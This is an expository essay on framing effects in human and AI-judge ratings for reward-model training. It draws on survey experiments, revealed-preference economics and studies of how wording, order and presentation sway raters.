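The rater cares about deaths, but mostly when he reads about them, since the extra 20 deaths lowered his score by 21 points in the mortality wording. A developer who changed the death rate in only one wording would think he was either nearly indifferent to it or quite responsive to it, depending on the wording. Across all four scores, his reason sensitivity averages 12.5 points and his frame sensitivity 25.5.

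*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a four-way comparison of this kind on a reward learned through a game modelled on the Turing test. The researchers took 100 correct answers in each of four areas, including arithmetic and programming. They made three altered versions of each answer: one with a small edit that made it wrong, such as a reversed comparison in a program, one with a harmless comment-like opening, and one with both. The errors lowered the reward more than the openings did in every area, and the correct version scored higher in at least 91.5% of comparisons. A program could confirm that the edits made the answers wrong. Medical advice can rarely be checked this way, so people have to judge which version is worse.

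### Why stability is not enough

A rater who gives every recommendation a score of 70 has a perfect frame sensitivity of zero, and only his reason sensitivity, which is also zero, shows the problem. The opposite failure is a rater whose score changes after any edit. He seems to respond to reasons until someone tests him with a rewording that leaves the reasons unchanged.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how often an AI judge keeps its verdict after a harmless edit and how often it changes its verdict after a meaningful one. They prove that a judge's score on one half of such a test doesn't limit its score on the other. A judge that never changes its verdict scores 1 and 0, and one that always changes it scores 0 and 1. Both judges are useless, but each averages 0.5, so developers need to report the two scores separately.

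The researchers then asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits to layout, style or word order, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that human annotators thought made the claim exceed the evidence. They reacted to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for instance from some cases to all, and to 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". All seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. A judge may also have lowered its score without changing its verdict.

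People's ethical judgments can change a lot when a single word changes the reason for an action. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had 374 people rate the ethics of 30 actions from −4 to +4. Each person read either the original descriptions or versions with a few words changed to alter the meaning. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" averaged −2.94, while doing so "to shave him" averaged 0.48. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, rated the same two actions −3.90 and −3.82. Over all 30 actions, the average human rating moved 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for the model's.

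These human ratings show that a small edit can bring out a large difference in reasons, but the study had no versions that changed only the frame, so we can't compare the 2.20 points with a wording effect. PluriHarms allows a rough comparison for the same raters. On the four unequal pairs of requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters scored the milder request more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%). On the pairs judged equivalent, 16.7% of scores moved by more than 30 points. If those pairs really were equivalent, large reactions to wording may be more common than clear mistakes about harm.

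Another check is which reasons a judge can recognize. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models identify largely the same morally relevant features when researchers add irrelevant details to a case. This is evidence of receptivity to reasons, but a model could still list the right features while letting the irrelevant details change its score.

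### Subtracting the rater's own noise

People rarely give the same score twice, and this noise doesn't cancel out in frame sensitivity, which counts every difference as positive. If one rater's repeated scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, two scores for the same text will differ by 5.6 points on average, so a rater unaffected by wording would appear to have a frame sensitivity of 5.6. Reason sensitivity doesn't have this problem, because random rises and falls cancel over many items.

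To correct for noise, it is better to square the differences before averaging them, then subtract the average for repeated ratings from the average for different wordings. With a true wording effect of 17 points and the same noise, the average squared difference is 339 between wordings and 50 between repeats. Subtracting leaves 289, whose square root is 17. Subtracting the unsquared averages works when wording has no effect, but removes too much when the effect is large. In this example, it would subtract 5.6 from about 17, leaving only 11.4.

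For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can compare how often a judge changes its answer when the wording changes and when the reasons change. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave AI judges records of what AI agents had done and asked whether the behaviour was safe under a written policy. They reworded the policy, and three annotators had to agree that its meaning was the same. Separately, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. They also repeated identical requests to measure how often verdicts changed by chance.

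| AI judge | Verdicts that change when nothing changes | Extra changes after an equivalent rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Before noise was subtracted, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3-Flash each changed about 8% or 9% of their verdicts after a rewording. Noise accounted for most of GPT-5.4-mini's changes but less than half of Gemini-3-Flash's.

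In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as an equivalent rewording did, and almost all of the policy's changes went in the expected direction. These results don't support their conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge they tested, showed no overall wording effect beyond noise. The lenient policy changes the standard rather than the behaviour, so the closest parallel for human raters is a change in their guidelines.

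Noise can also hide a wording effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges 880 items under two equivalent instructions, with repeats. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks with two possible answers. Grouping the five ratings into high and low shrank the 18.1-point drop to 7.4 points, so much of the difference between the coherence task and the others came from the finer scale.

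The researchers also ran one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, inside agent software instead of through a direct connection. Its agreement with itself on identical requests fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, so its smaller loss of agreement on the coherence task, 12.4 points instead of 20.6, may not be an improvement.

Noise in a judge's verdicts can hide the effect of a change in wording. Suppose a judge never contradicts itself under the same wording, and a new wording reverses its verdict on a fifth of the items. Its agreement falls by 20 points, from 100% to 80%. A noisy judge might have a 60% chance of saying yes to each item under one wording and a 40% chance under the other. Its chance of saying yes also changes by 20 points, but its agreement falls by only 4, from 52% under the same wording to 48% across wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about a judge that agrees with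 itself less than 90% of the time. Developers could sensibly set a similar limit for human raters.

### Edits that change too much or too little

An edit meant to change only the wording can accidentally change a reason. Chen and colleagues had a language model pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which imply that other people accept the claim. Most annotators judged that the padding had changed what the claim asserted in 67.4% of the first 46 sentences. Three rounds of new instructions to the model didn't solve the problem. A program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

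Even then, the annotators disagreed about the padded sentences. One thought that a more precise description usually changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The researchers left padding out of their results, which seems right, because a test can't measure the effect of wording alone if people disagree about whether only the wording has changed.

When reviewers check altered versions of a moral dilemma, it is better to ask them whether anything in the new version should change the verdict than whether it keeps the central conflict. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers examined 100 altered versions of everyday moral dilemmas. They agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict, and 94% passed every check. But some of the edits added social proof or had the narrator admit to a pattern of behaviour. Having done the same thing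 before can be a reason to blame someone, even if the central conflict stays the same.

Edits to the reasons can fail in the opposite way, by leaving the reasons unchanged. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one kind of edit turned a single observation into a general statement. Annotators agreed that this made the claim go too far in only 26 of 45 cases. If the researchers had kept the other 19, they would have blamed the judges for ignoring a change in the reasons that the edit hadn't made.

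Longer texts need more checking. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests AI judges with paraphrases, layout changes, repeats and answers rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. When the researchers used a language model to insert rule violations into records of AI agents at work, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records. The researchers attributed this mainly to the model's safety restrictions.

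They found no judge that was reliable on every benchmark. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave paraphrased student essays the expected score only 40% of the time. That test used ten essays, so the figure is imprecise but worth investigating.

### One rater or two groups

A developer can show both versions to the same raters (a within-rater design) or show each version to a different group of raters (a between-rater design).

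Within-rater designs need far fewer people. Suppose scores for one text vary between people with a standard deviation of 20, while one person's repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that a new wording shifts everyone's score by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 250 people in each group if each person sees only one version, but fewer than 20 people in total if each person sees both.

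Comparing groups can also miss wording effects that go in opposite directions. If the mortality wording takes 17 points off half the raters' scores and adds 17 to the rest, the averages will be equal even though every rater has a frame sensitivity of 17.

People who see both versions may remember the first when they judge the second. A rater who recalls giving the survival version 78 might give the mortality version 78 to be consistent. Researchers usually try to prevent this with a delay or unrelated questions in between. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested such precautions in three experiments in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*. They found framing effects without the precautions, and no convincing evidence that the precautions helped much. So memory doesn't remove framing effects altogether, though they are often smaller when the same people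 judge both versions.

AI judges have an advantage here because a developer can start each judgement in a new conversation, with no record of the last one. Including earlier scores in the request removes this advantage. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that AI judges no longer evaluate independently when they receive previous scores.

Seeing the second version can change a rater's judgement even if she has no wish to be consistent. After reading that 90 patients survive, she reads about the 10 deaths with both descriptions in mind, and may think about the operation more carefully than she did at first. Her second score is then a poor guide to what she would have said if she had seen the mortality version first. Hiding the purpose of the test doesn't help, because she has still read the first version. Aczel and colleagues say their results fit accounts in which the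 two versions of a framing problem are different tasks.

It is probably best to combine the designs by showing half the raters the survival version first and half the mortality version first, then showing everyone the other version. The first ratings allow a comparison between groups that isn't affected by memory of the other version, and the full set shows how individuals change. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* describes an experiment analysed in both ways. In the first choices of its 96 participants, 60% of those who read about losses took the riskier option, compared with 38% of those who read about gains. If the two analyses disagree, the first ratings are the better guide to ordinary feedback, where a rater usually sees only one version.

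### Frames and reasons that the test leaves out

Comparing versions of an answer does not reveal a bias that affects them all equally. If both descriptions of the operation sound equally confident, the two scores may be equally inflated, and the difference between them won't show it. Information displayed beside the answer can cause the same problem. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the answers the same and swapped only the labels saying who had written them. In one set of comparisons, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22 percentage points. A test that reworded the answers but left the labels alone would have missed this effect.

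The rating question is also a frame, and it is usually the same in every version. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two AI judges on ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions, with 20 trials each. For several questions, a judge's most common answer changed with the instructions.

A test that varies too few reasons can also miss the ones a rater ignores. The rater who reacts to deaths during the operation may not notice when the adviser leaves out the five-year survival figure, and varying only the death rate would not reveal this. Those AI judges that overlooked missing hedges would have looked better if researchers had tested them only on quantifiers.

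The framing effect can depend on the facts. In the experiment with 96 participants, the overall difference came entirely from gambles with a high probability of gain, where 79% took the risk when they read about losses and 29% when they read about gains. With a low probability of gain, the figures were 42% and 46%, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the researchers had used only the low-probability gambles, they would have found no framing effect.

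Very large changes in the reasons can make a rater look better than he is. Almost anyone will mark down an operation that kills every patient, but an approval model mostly chooses between answers much closer in quality. Dev and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right verdict on 15 of 16 agent records edited to follow the rules, but on only 11 of 16 edited to break them. They attribute the lower score to the model missing subtle violations. For the lung operation, a developer would learn more by comparing 10 deaths with 15 than by comparing 10 with 100.

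## Recovering approval when each rater sees only one frame

Developers can measure how much wording sways a rater by showing her two versions of the same answer, but in most rating datasets each rater sees only one version. Economists have the same problem with pension plans. Some firms enrol new employees unless they opt out, others wait for them to sign up, and each employee faces only one of these rules. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) works out what such records can still reveal about people's preferences.

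Suppose the AI adviser's answer comes in a hedged version and a confident version with the same content, and each rater sees only one version and approves or rejects it. Of the raters who see the hedged version, 40% approve, compared with 65% of those who see the confident version. (Goldin and Reck use the same percentages for customers who let a company use their data.) How many raters approve of the answer itself?

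### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck's method depends on four assumptions. Applied to ratings, they are:

- **Frame separability:** whether a rater really approves of the answer does not depend on its tone.
- **Random assignment:** the version a rater sees is unrelated to her views and to how easily tone sways her.
- **The consistency principle:** a rater who would give both versions the same verdict really holds that opinion.
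- **Frame monotonicity:** if the confident tone changes a rater's verdict, it changes it from rejection to approval, never the reverse.

A developer can randomly assign the version each rater sees. In ordinary feedback, tone may not be random, because the policy determines it and may sound more confident on easy questions. Raters might then approve of confident answers more often simply because those answers are better.

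### The consistent raters

Under monotonicity, anyone who approves of the hedged version would also approve of the confident one, so 40% of raters would approve of both. The 35% who reject the confident version would also reject the hedged one. That leaves 25% whose verdict depends on the tone. Random assignment lets us apply these percentages to all the raters, but we can't tell whether a particular person who approved of the confident version belongs to the 40% or the 25%.

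| | Would reject the confident version | Would approve of the confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Would reject the hedged version | 35% | 25% |
| Would approve of the hedged version | 0% | 40% |

Write $Y(0)$ for the approval rate of the hedged version and $Y(1)$ for that of the confident version. The share of consistent raters is

$$1-\left(Y(1)-Y(0)\right) = 1-(0.65-0.40) = 0.75$$

and the approval rate among them is

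$$\frac{Y(0)}{Y(0)+1-Y(1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.75} \approx 0.53$$

Averaging the two observed rates gives 52.5%, which is almost the same as the approval rate among consistent raters, but only because those raters are almost evenly divided. If the observed rates were 60% and 90%, the average would be 75%, while 86% of consistent raters would approve. When developers assign the tone at random, half of the raters who follow it approve and half disapprove, which pulls the average towards 50%. An approval model trained on such ratings would understate the difference between good and bad answers, even though the assignment favoured neither tone.

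The arithmetic also works for comparisons. If 70% of raters prefer answer A when it appears on the left and 55% when it appears on the right, then 85% are consistent, and about 65% of those prefer A.

Consistent raters can still be wrong, for example if they miss the same invented citation in both versions. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method would misclassify a bias as a preference if the bias affected people equally under every frame studied. The 53% approval rate therefore excludes the influence of tone but not other errors.

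The estimate is also imprecise unless many people rate the same answer. A formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) would give a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 62% with 100 raters per version. Even 1,000 raters per version would barely establish that most consistent raters approve. A developer with only a few ratings per answer would have to pool similar answers and accept an estimate for the whole group.

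### The raters whom tone sways

We don't know from the ratings what the other 25% think of the answer itself. If none of them really approve, the approval rate among all raters is 40%, and if all of them do, it is 65%. The true rate could be anywhere between the two observed rates, so we can't tell whether a majority approves.

We could narrow the range by assuming that the consistent raters are typical, which would make the rate 53% for everyone. Goldin and Reck found reason to doubt this kind of assumption in records from a large American firm. There, 49% of employees enrolled in the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% when they had to opt out. By the formulas above, 63% were consistent, and 78% of those wanted to be in the plan. But groups with a larger share of consistent employees also tended to have a larger share who wanted to enrol, so the consistent employees were probably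 not typical.

A weaker assumption is that consistent and inconsistent people want the same things if they are alike in pay, age, sex and race. On that assumption, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the inconsistent employees and 75% of all employees wanted to enrol.

Developers could group raters by expertise and make a separate estimate for each group. Suppose half of the raters have medical training, and their approval rises only from 45% to 50% with the confident tone, while approval among the rest rises from 35% to 80%. The overall rates are still 40% and 65%. Consistent raters approve 47% of the time in the trained group and 64% in the untrained group, so the estimate for everyone is 55.5%. This estimate would be too low if, within each group, raters who thought the answer dangerous took more care to look past its tone, because the consistent raters would then include too many who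 reject it.

We learn far less if monotonicity fails, which happens if some doctors distrust a confident answer and approve only of the hedged one. Up to 35% of raters could be like this, because 35% reject the confident version. At that extreme, 5% would approve of both versions, 60% would approve only of the confident one, and nobody would reject both. The 53% approval rate among consistent raters therefore becomes a minimum, and the rate among all raters could be anything from 5% to 100%, because we don't know the swayed raters' real opinions.

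Majority approval under each tone doesn't show that most raters would approve under both. If 55% approved of the hedged version and 65% of the confident one, real approval, meaning approval regardless of tone, could be as low as 20%. One-frame data can't prove monotonicity, the assumption that anyone who approves of the hedged version would also approve of the confident one. But a developer can disprove it by finding a group, such as doctors, that approves of the confident version less often than the hedged one. A small sample of raters who see both versions would also help.

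### Decision quality instruments

Another way to learn about the swayed raters is to make some of them harder to sway. Goldin and Reck use the term *decision quality instrument* for a change in circumstances that affects how easily a frame sways people but not what they prefer. For example, researchers might vary how long people have to choose, or ask some of them to memorise a ten-digit number first.

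Suppose a developer randomly gives some raters ten seconds and others two minutes. With percentages from Goldin and Reck's hypothetical example, the results are:

| Time allowed | Approve of hedged version | Approve of confident version | Consistent | Approval among consistent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |
| Two minutes | 45% | 50% | 95% | 47% |

The extra time makes another 20% of raters consistent. The share who approve of both versions rises only from 40% to 45%, so just a quarter of the newly consistent raters approve of the answer once tone stops swaying them. The range for the share of all raters who really approve also narrows, to between 45% and 50%. That is at most half, whereas 53% of the consistent raters approved when they had ten seconds.

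This reasoning assumes that extra time makes nobody easier to sway and doesn't change what raters would really approve of. The second assumption is doubtful for AI answers. With two minutes, a rater may notice that the adviser left out the five-year survival figure and reject the answer for that reason. Goldin and Reck suggest testing an instrument where there is no framing effect. If extra time still changes the ratings there, it affects them in some way other than by protecting raters from the frame.

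The estimate also needs a lot of data, because it depends on the small group whose behaviour changes. Even with 1,000 raters in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval around that 25% would run from about 8% to 42%.

### Using only choices that do not conflict

A more cautious approach leaves open what the swayed raters really think. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when both are available, whatever the circumstances. Where her choices conflict, they would "live with whatever ambiguity remains". A developer who followed this rule would train only on comparisons in which a rater favours the same answer under every frame.

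The rule never overrules a rater and requires no theory of why frames affect her. But Goldin and Reck point out that it is hard to apply when researchers observe each person under only one frame, and that it gives no information about people whom the frame sways. It would probably also discard many close comparisons, where an approval model most needs guidance, because tone can change a verdict more easily when two answers are almost equally good.

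Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to resolve some conflicts by setting aside choices people made while confused or manipulated. A developer might drop ratings of confident answers after showing that the tone hides factual errors. She would need evidence beyond the ratings, because she cannot tell from two conflicting verdicts alone which one to drop.

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) shows that whether knowing exactly how a frame affects raters is enough to recover their preferences depends on how they choose. Suppose a rater reads several drafts in order and picks the first that is good enough. If drafts A and C both qualify, she picks whichever comes first. A developer could know this rule and try every order without learning which of the two she thinks is better.

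Now suppose she sees drafts A to D on two pages and turns to the second page only if no draft on the first is available. By varying which drafts are available, the developer can learn how she ranks the drafts on each page. With A and B on the first page, he learns that she prefers A to B and C to D. With A and D on the first page instead, he learns that she prefers A to D and C to B. So she thinks A and C are the best two, and he should put them on the first page, even though he doesn't know which of the two she prefers.

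The order or layout distorts her choices in both cases, but the developer can undo the distortion only in the second. Benkert and Netzer show that choices never reveal enough to rule out any frame as worse than another when applying one frame and then a second has the same effect as applying the second alone. A person who always takes the default out of two options meets this condition. So does a rater who approves of every confident answer and rejects every hedged one, since her verdicts don't depend on what she thinks of the content.

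### Whether there is anything to recover

Some raters may have no underlying opinion to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists who try to reconstruct what people would choose if they reasoned without error. It argues that these economists treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

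Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but these facts may not determine how to weigh pleasure against health. If they don't, his choices could depend on the display just as Joe's do, without his making any mistake.

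Similarly, a careful rater might be unable to rank the two treatments, like the undecided lung cancer patient, and let the adviser's tone decide her verdict. If all the swayed raters were like her, there would be no true approval rate to find between 40% and 65%. The 53% figure would still describe the consistent raters. Goldin and Reck accept that anyone who thinks inconsistent people lack relevant preferences should stop at that figure.

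Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions the criticism, arguing that we can sometimes identify a person's underlying preference without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which of the two is the real him doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is.

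Hausman also suggests studying preferences in settings that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased. Developers face much the same difficulty when they decide whether raters should compare answers or score them separately.

Another reply is to define a person's corrected preferences as the ones she would have after making the fewest changes needed to become consistent. This avoids the inner agent, but it doesn't produce a unique answer. A rater who gives the lung operation an 8 in one wording and a 6 in the other could become consistent by raising the 6 or lowering the 8.

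Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule is less vulnerable to the objection because they treat choices themselves as guidance, not as signs of something deeper. Thoma (2021) argues that their framework can withstand such criticism if economists rethink its normative foundations.

The objection seems strong for close decisions but weak for plain mistakes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for identical energy has probably made a mistake. Similarly, we don't need a theory of a rater's inner self to say that she has made a mistake if she approves of a confident answer with a wrong drug dose.

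### What separability takes for granted

Goldin and Reck's calculations can be applied to tone only if we first assume separability, which here means that tone does not affect which answer is better. In their example, a person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season affects which is better for her. If a confident tone is sometimes evidence that an answer is right, tone may not be a frame either.

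In the earlier example, the adviser is right 95% of the time when it sounds confident and 70% when it hedges. A rater who knows this, and who approves only of advice with at least an 80% chance of being right, would approve of the confident version and reject the hedged one, for a good reason both times. Yet the formula would count her among the 25% swayed by tone and leave her out of the 53% figure. If all of that 25% reasoned as she does, the observed percentages would be the same, but 40% would be the right approval rate for the hedged version and 65% for the confident one, with no framing effect to remove.

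When a developer assigns tone at random, the tone carries no information about whether a particular answer is right. But a rater who doesn't know the tone was random can still reasonably treat it as evidence, so random assignment doesn't settle whether the rater's approval responds to reasons or to framing.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating frames from parts of the option by asking whether something would stay the same if someone else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it is part of the car, while the moment at which a person chooses is tied to that person, so it is a frame. By this test, the time limit on a rating is a frame, but the adviser's tone is part of the answer, since patients will read it whoever does the rating. If the question is whether surgery is the right treatment, however, the tone is not part of what is being judged. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts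 may draw the line in different places.

Outside evidence can sometimes show whether people treat a frame as information. Goldin and Reck considered whether employees enrolled by default because they took the default as advice from their employer. If so, employees who had joined under the old rule should have moved their contributions to the new default rate, but they did not. Before interpreting the 53% as approval with the contamination removed, a developer would need similar evidence that raters did not treat confidence as a sign of accuracy.

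## Rating protocols that reduce framing effects

Estimating what raters would have said under another wording requires strong assumptions and a lot of data. Developers can avoid some of that work by changing the rating protocol so that wording has less influence. But any protocol has to present the options somehow, so each change introduces its own framing.

### Showing both frames

The most direct way to reduce the framing effect in ratings of the lung operation is to tell raters both that 90 of 100 patients survive it and that 10 die. This adds only a few words. In experiments, ratings made with both wordings often end up close to those made with one of the wordings alone, rather than midway between the two.

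In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) asked 404 medical students to choose between surgery and radiation. Of every 100 surgery patients, 50 survived the treatment and 40 were alive after five years. All the radiation patients survived the treatment, but only 20 of 100 were alive after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (sure of radiation) to 6 (sure of surgery). Those advising a patient averaged 3.41 when they read about survivors, 2.16 when they read about deaths and 3.03 when they read about both. The difference between 3.41 and 3.03 was not statistically significant. Students choosing for themselves showed no significant framing effect, but a rater who scores medical advice is more like the students advising a patient.

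*Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for a choice between a harsher, more effective treatment and a milder one. People who read only the negative wording found the harsher treatment less desirable than people who read the positive wording or both wordings.

In *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, Mazur and Hickam (1990) showed patients both survival and mortality figures at one month, one year and five years, and the patients chose as people usually do when they see only mortality. When they showed figures for six points in time, patients and physicians chose as people usually do when they see only survival, so the number of time points itself acted as a frame.

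The order and completeness of a combined description may also matter. Peng and colleagues' version mentioned the patients who "live" through surgery before those who "die", and said that all radiation patients live through treatment without adding that none die. Developers who show both frames should therefore vary which comes first, and should not assume the result is neutral.

### Rewriting answers in one style

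A developer can have an editor or a language model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before raters see it. This could reduce the influence of tone, length, flattery, and whether an answer reports how many people survive or how many die.

The lung cancer problem shows how much a clearer text can reduce framing effects. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people were misreading the mortality version. In that version, 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before, but a reader who adds them up gets 108 deaths among 100 patients, compared with 101 for radiation.

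In the first experiment, 81.3% of students chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. Students of medicine and statistics also showed the framing effect. In a second experiment, 64.4% of students given the original wording chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. Other students read clarified wording. Their mortality version stated that 10 patients die during treatment, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years, and the survival version had a similar clarification. With the clarified wording, 73.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 71.1% in the mortality version.

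Much of this framing effect may therefore come from bad arithmetic, at least among these students. But with only 45 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −16 to 21 points, so a moderate framing effect could remain after the rewriting.

Rewriting is riskier when an editor has to judge what counts as style. A language model told to change only the wording can also change a claim, as Chen and colleagues found when they asked a model to pad sentences. Removing a confident tone can also remove evidence.

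In the original lung cancer study, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people were more attracted to surgery, relative to radiation, when the treatments were named. Hiding the names might remove a prejudice, but it also stops raters from using what they know about each treatment.

The common style is also a frame, and a dry style may make a kind answer look cold. Developers can collect a second rating of the original text for clarity and kindness, though this gives raters more work.

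### Random order

Rating software can randomize which of two answers appears on the left. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Randomising the order of the two answers takes almost no effort and prevents position from consistently helping one of them. But a rater who always picks the right-hand answer will still do so, which adds noise to the results, just as randomly assigned tone does. Showing each pair in both orders reveals such raters but doubles the work. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI judges can tell when a response makes appropriate use of a user's history, the judges picked the same response in both orders for 90.5% of pairs.

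The order of whole tasks also matters, because raters may compare each answer with the one they just read. Shuffling the tasks spreads this influence across the answers but does not remove it.

### Side by side or one at a time

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews many cases in which people favour one option when they see two together and the other when they see each alone. In one experiment, 202 students said how much they would pay for CD players that differed in capacity and sound distortion, where less distortion is better. Some students also learned that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

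| How students saw the players | Holds 5 CDs, 0.003% distortion | Holds 20 CDs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Together, range not given | $228 | $204 |
| Separately, range not given | $212 | $256 |
| Together, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Separately, range given | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw one player without knowing the range of distortion couldn't tell whether its distortion was good or bad, so they relied on capacity. Comparing the players or knowing the range solved this problem. A patient's chance of surviving five years is probably hard to judge alone too, since most raters don't know what is normal for lung cancer, while a confident tone is easy to notice in a single answer. Showing raters two treatments together or telling them the usual range should help them use the survival figures.

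Comparison can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Hsee and colleagues imagine a customer who buys ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better than another pair in the shop. At home he can't hear the difference, but he has to look at them every day. Patients usually read only one answer, so a difference in style that raters notice only when comparing answers may matter little to them.

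AI judges provide evidence for both concerns. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had liked less and rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing the facts. The rewritten answer then won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two answers directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately.

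In *PersEvalBench*, by contrast, direct comparison identified the better response in 89.0% of pairs and separate scores in only 63.0%. Most of the shortfall came from ties, which made up 35.9% of pairs. The worse response scored higher in only about 1% of pairs under separate scoring, but won about 11% of direct comparisons. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scores to about 81%, still below that of direct comparison.

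Both studies tested AI judges, so the percentages may not apply to people. It seems sensible to have raters score each answer alone, then compare the answers side by side, and to keep both results. If a rater prefers the answer they had scored lower, the developer can check whether the rater noticed a missing fact or responded to a more impressive tone.

### A "no opinion" option

A rater who has no view but must enter a score may rely on whatever cue is most noticeable. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a settled view of the lung recommendation, and 45 of them approve. The other 40 approve of a confident version and reject a hedged one, so approval is 85% for the confident version and 45% for the hedged one. If those 40 could decline to answer and did so, approval of both versions would be 45 of the remaining 60 raters, or 75%.

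Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. That doesn't show that the people who chose the option were the ones who didn't know. Tired raters may use it to save effort, and if describing an outcome in terms of deaths makes more raters decline, average approval will still depend on the wording. Developers also lose data on difficult cases when raters decline to judge them.

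An option not to pick a winner has to distinguish between "these answers are equally good" and "I can't judge them". Even then, raters may not use it. Tripathi and colleagues let AI judges declare a tie between answers of equal quality, but the judges did so in only 2.4% to 7.3% of direct comparisons. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied 84.6% to 93.2% of the time.

### Changing the question

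In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether the question alone can change what raters report. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle normally loses one point for each move, gains one for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

A preference between routes might reflect the points collected along each route, which the researchers call partial return, or it might reflect regret, meaning how far each route falls short of the best available moves. They illustrate the difference with a lottery, where a winning ticket has a better outcome than a losing one, but buying either was a poor decision.

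Nine people answered each of these questions about the same set of routes:

- "Which path do you prefer?" was the neutral question.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to make people judge by partial return.
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to make them judge by regret.

The question about immediate outcomes moved people's preferences towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift was not statistically significant.

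For each set of preferences, the researchers then fitted a reward function, which assigns points to events in the game, and worked out how a vehicle would behave if it tried to maximise those points. When the fitting method assumed the kind of preference the question was meant to produce, both altered questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one.

These results show that the question can matter, but they don't show precisely how much. The researchers excluded 33 of their 60 recruits for poor understanding or inattention, and they compared the reward functions by looking at graphs, without a significance test.

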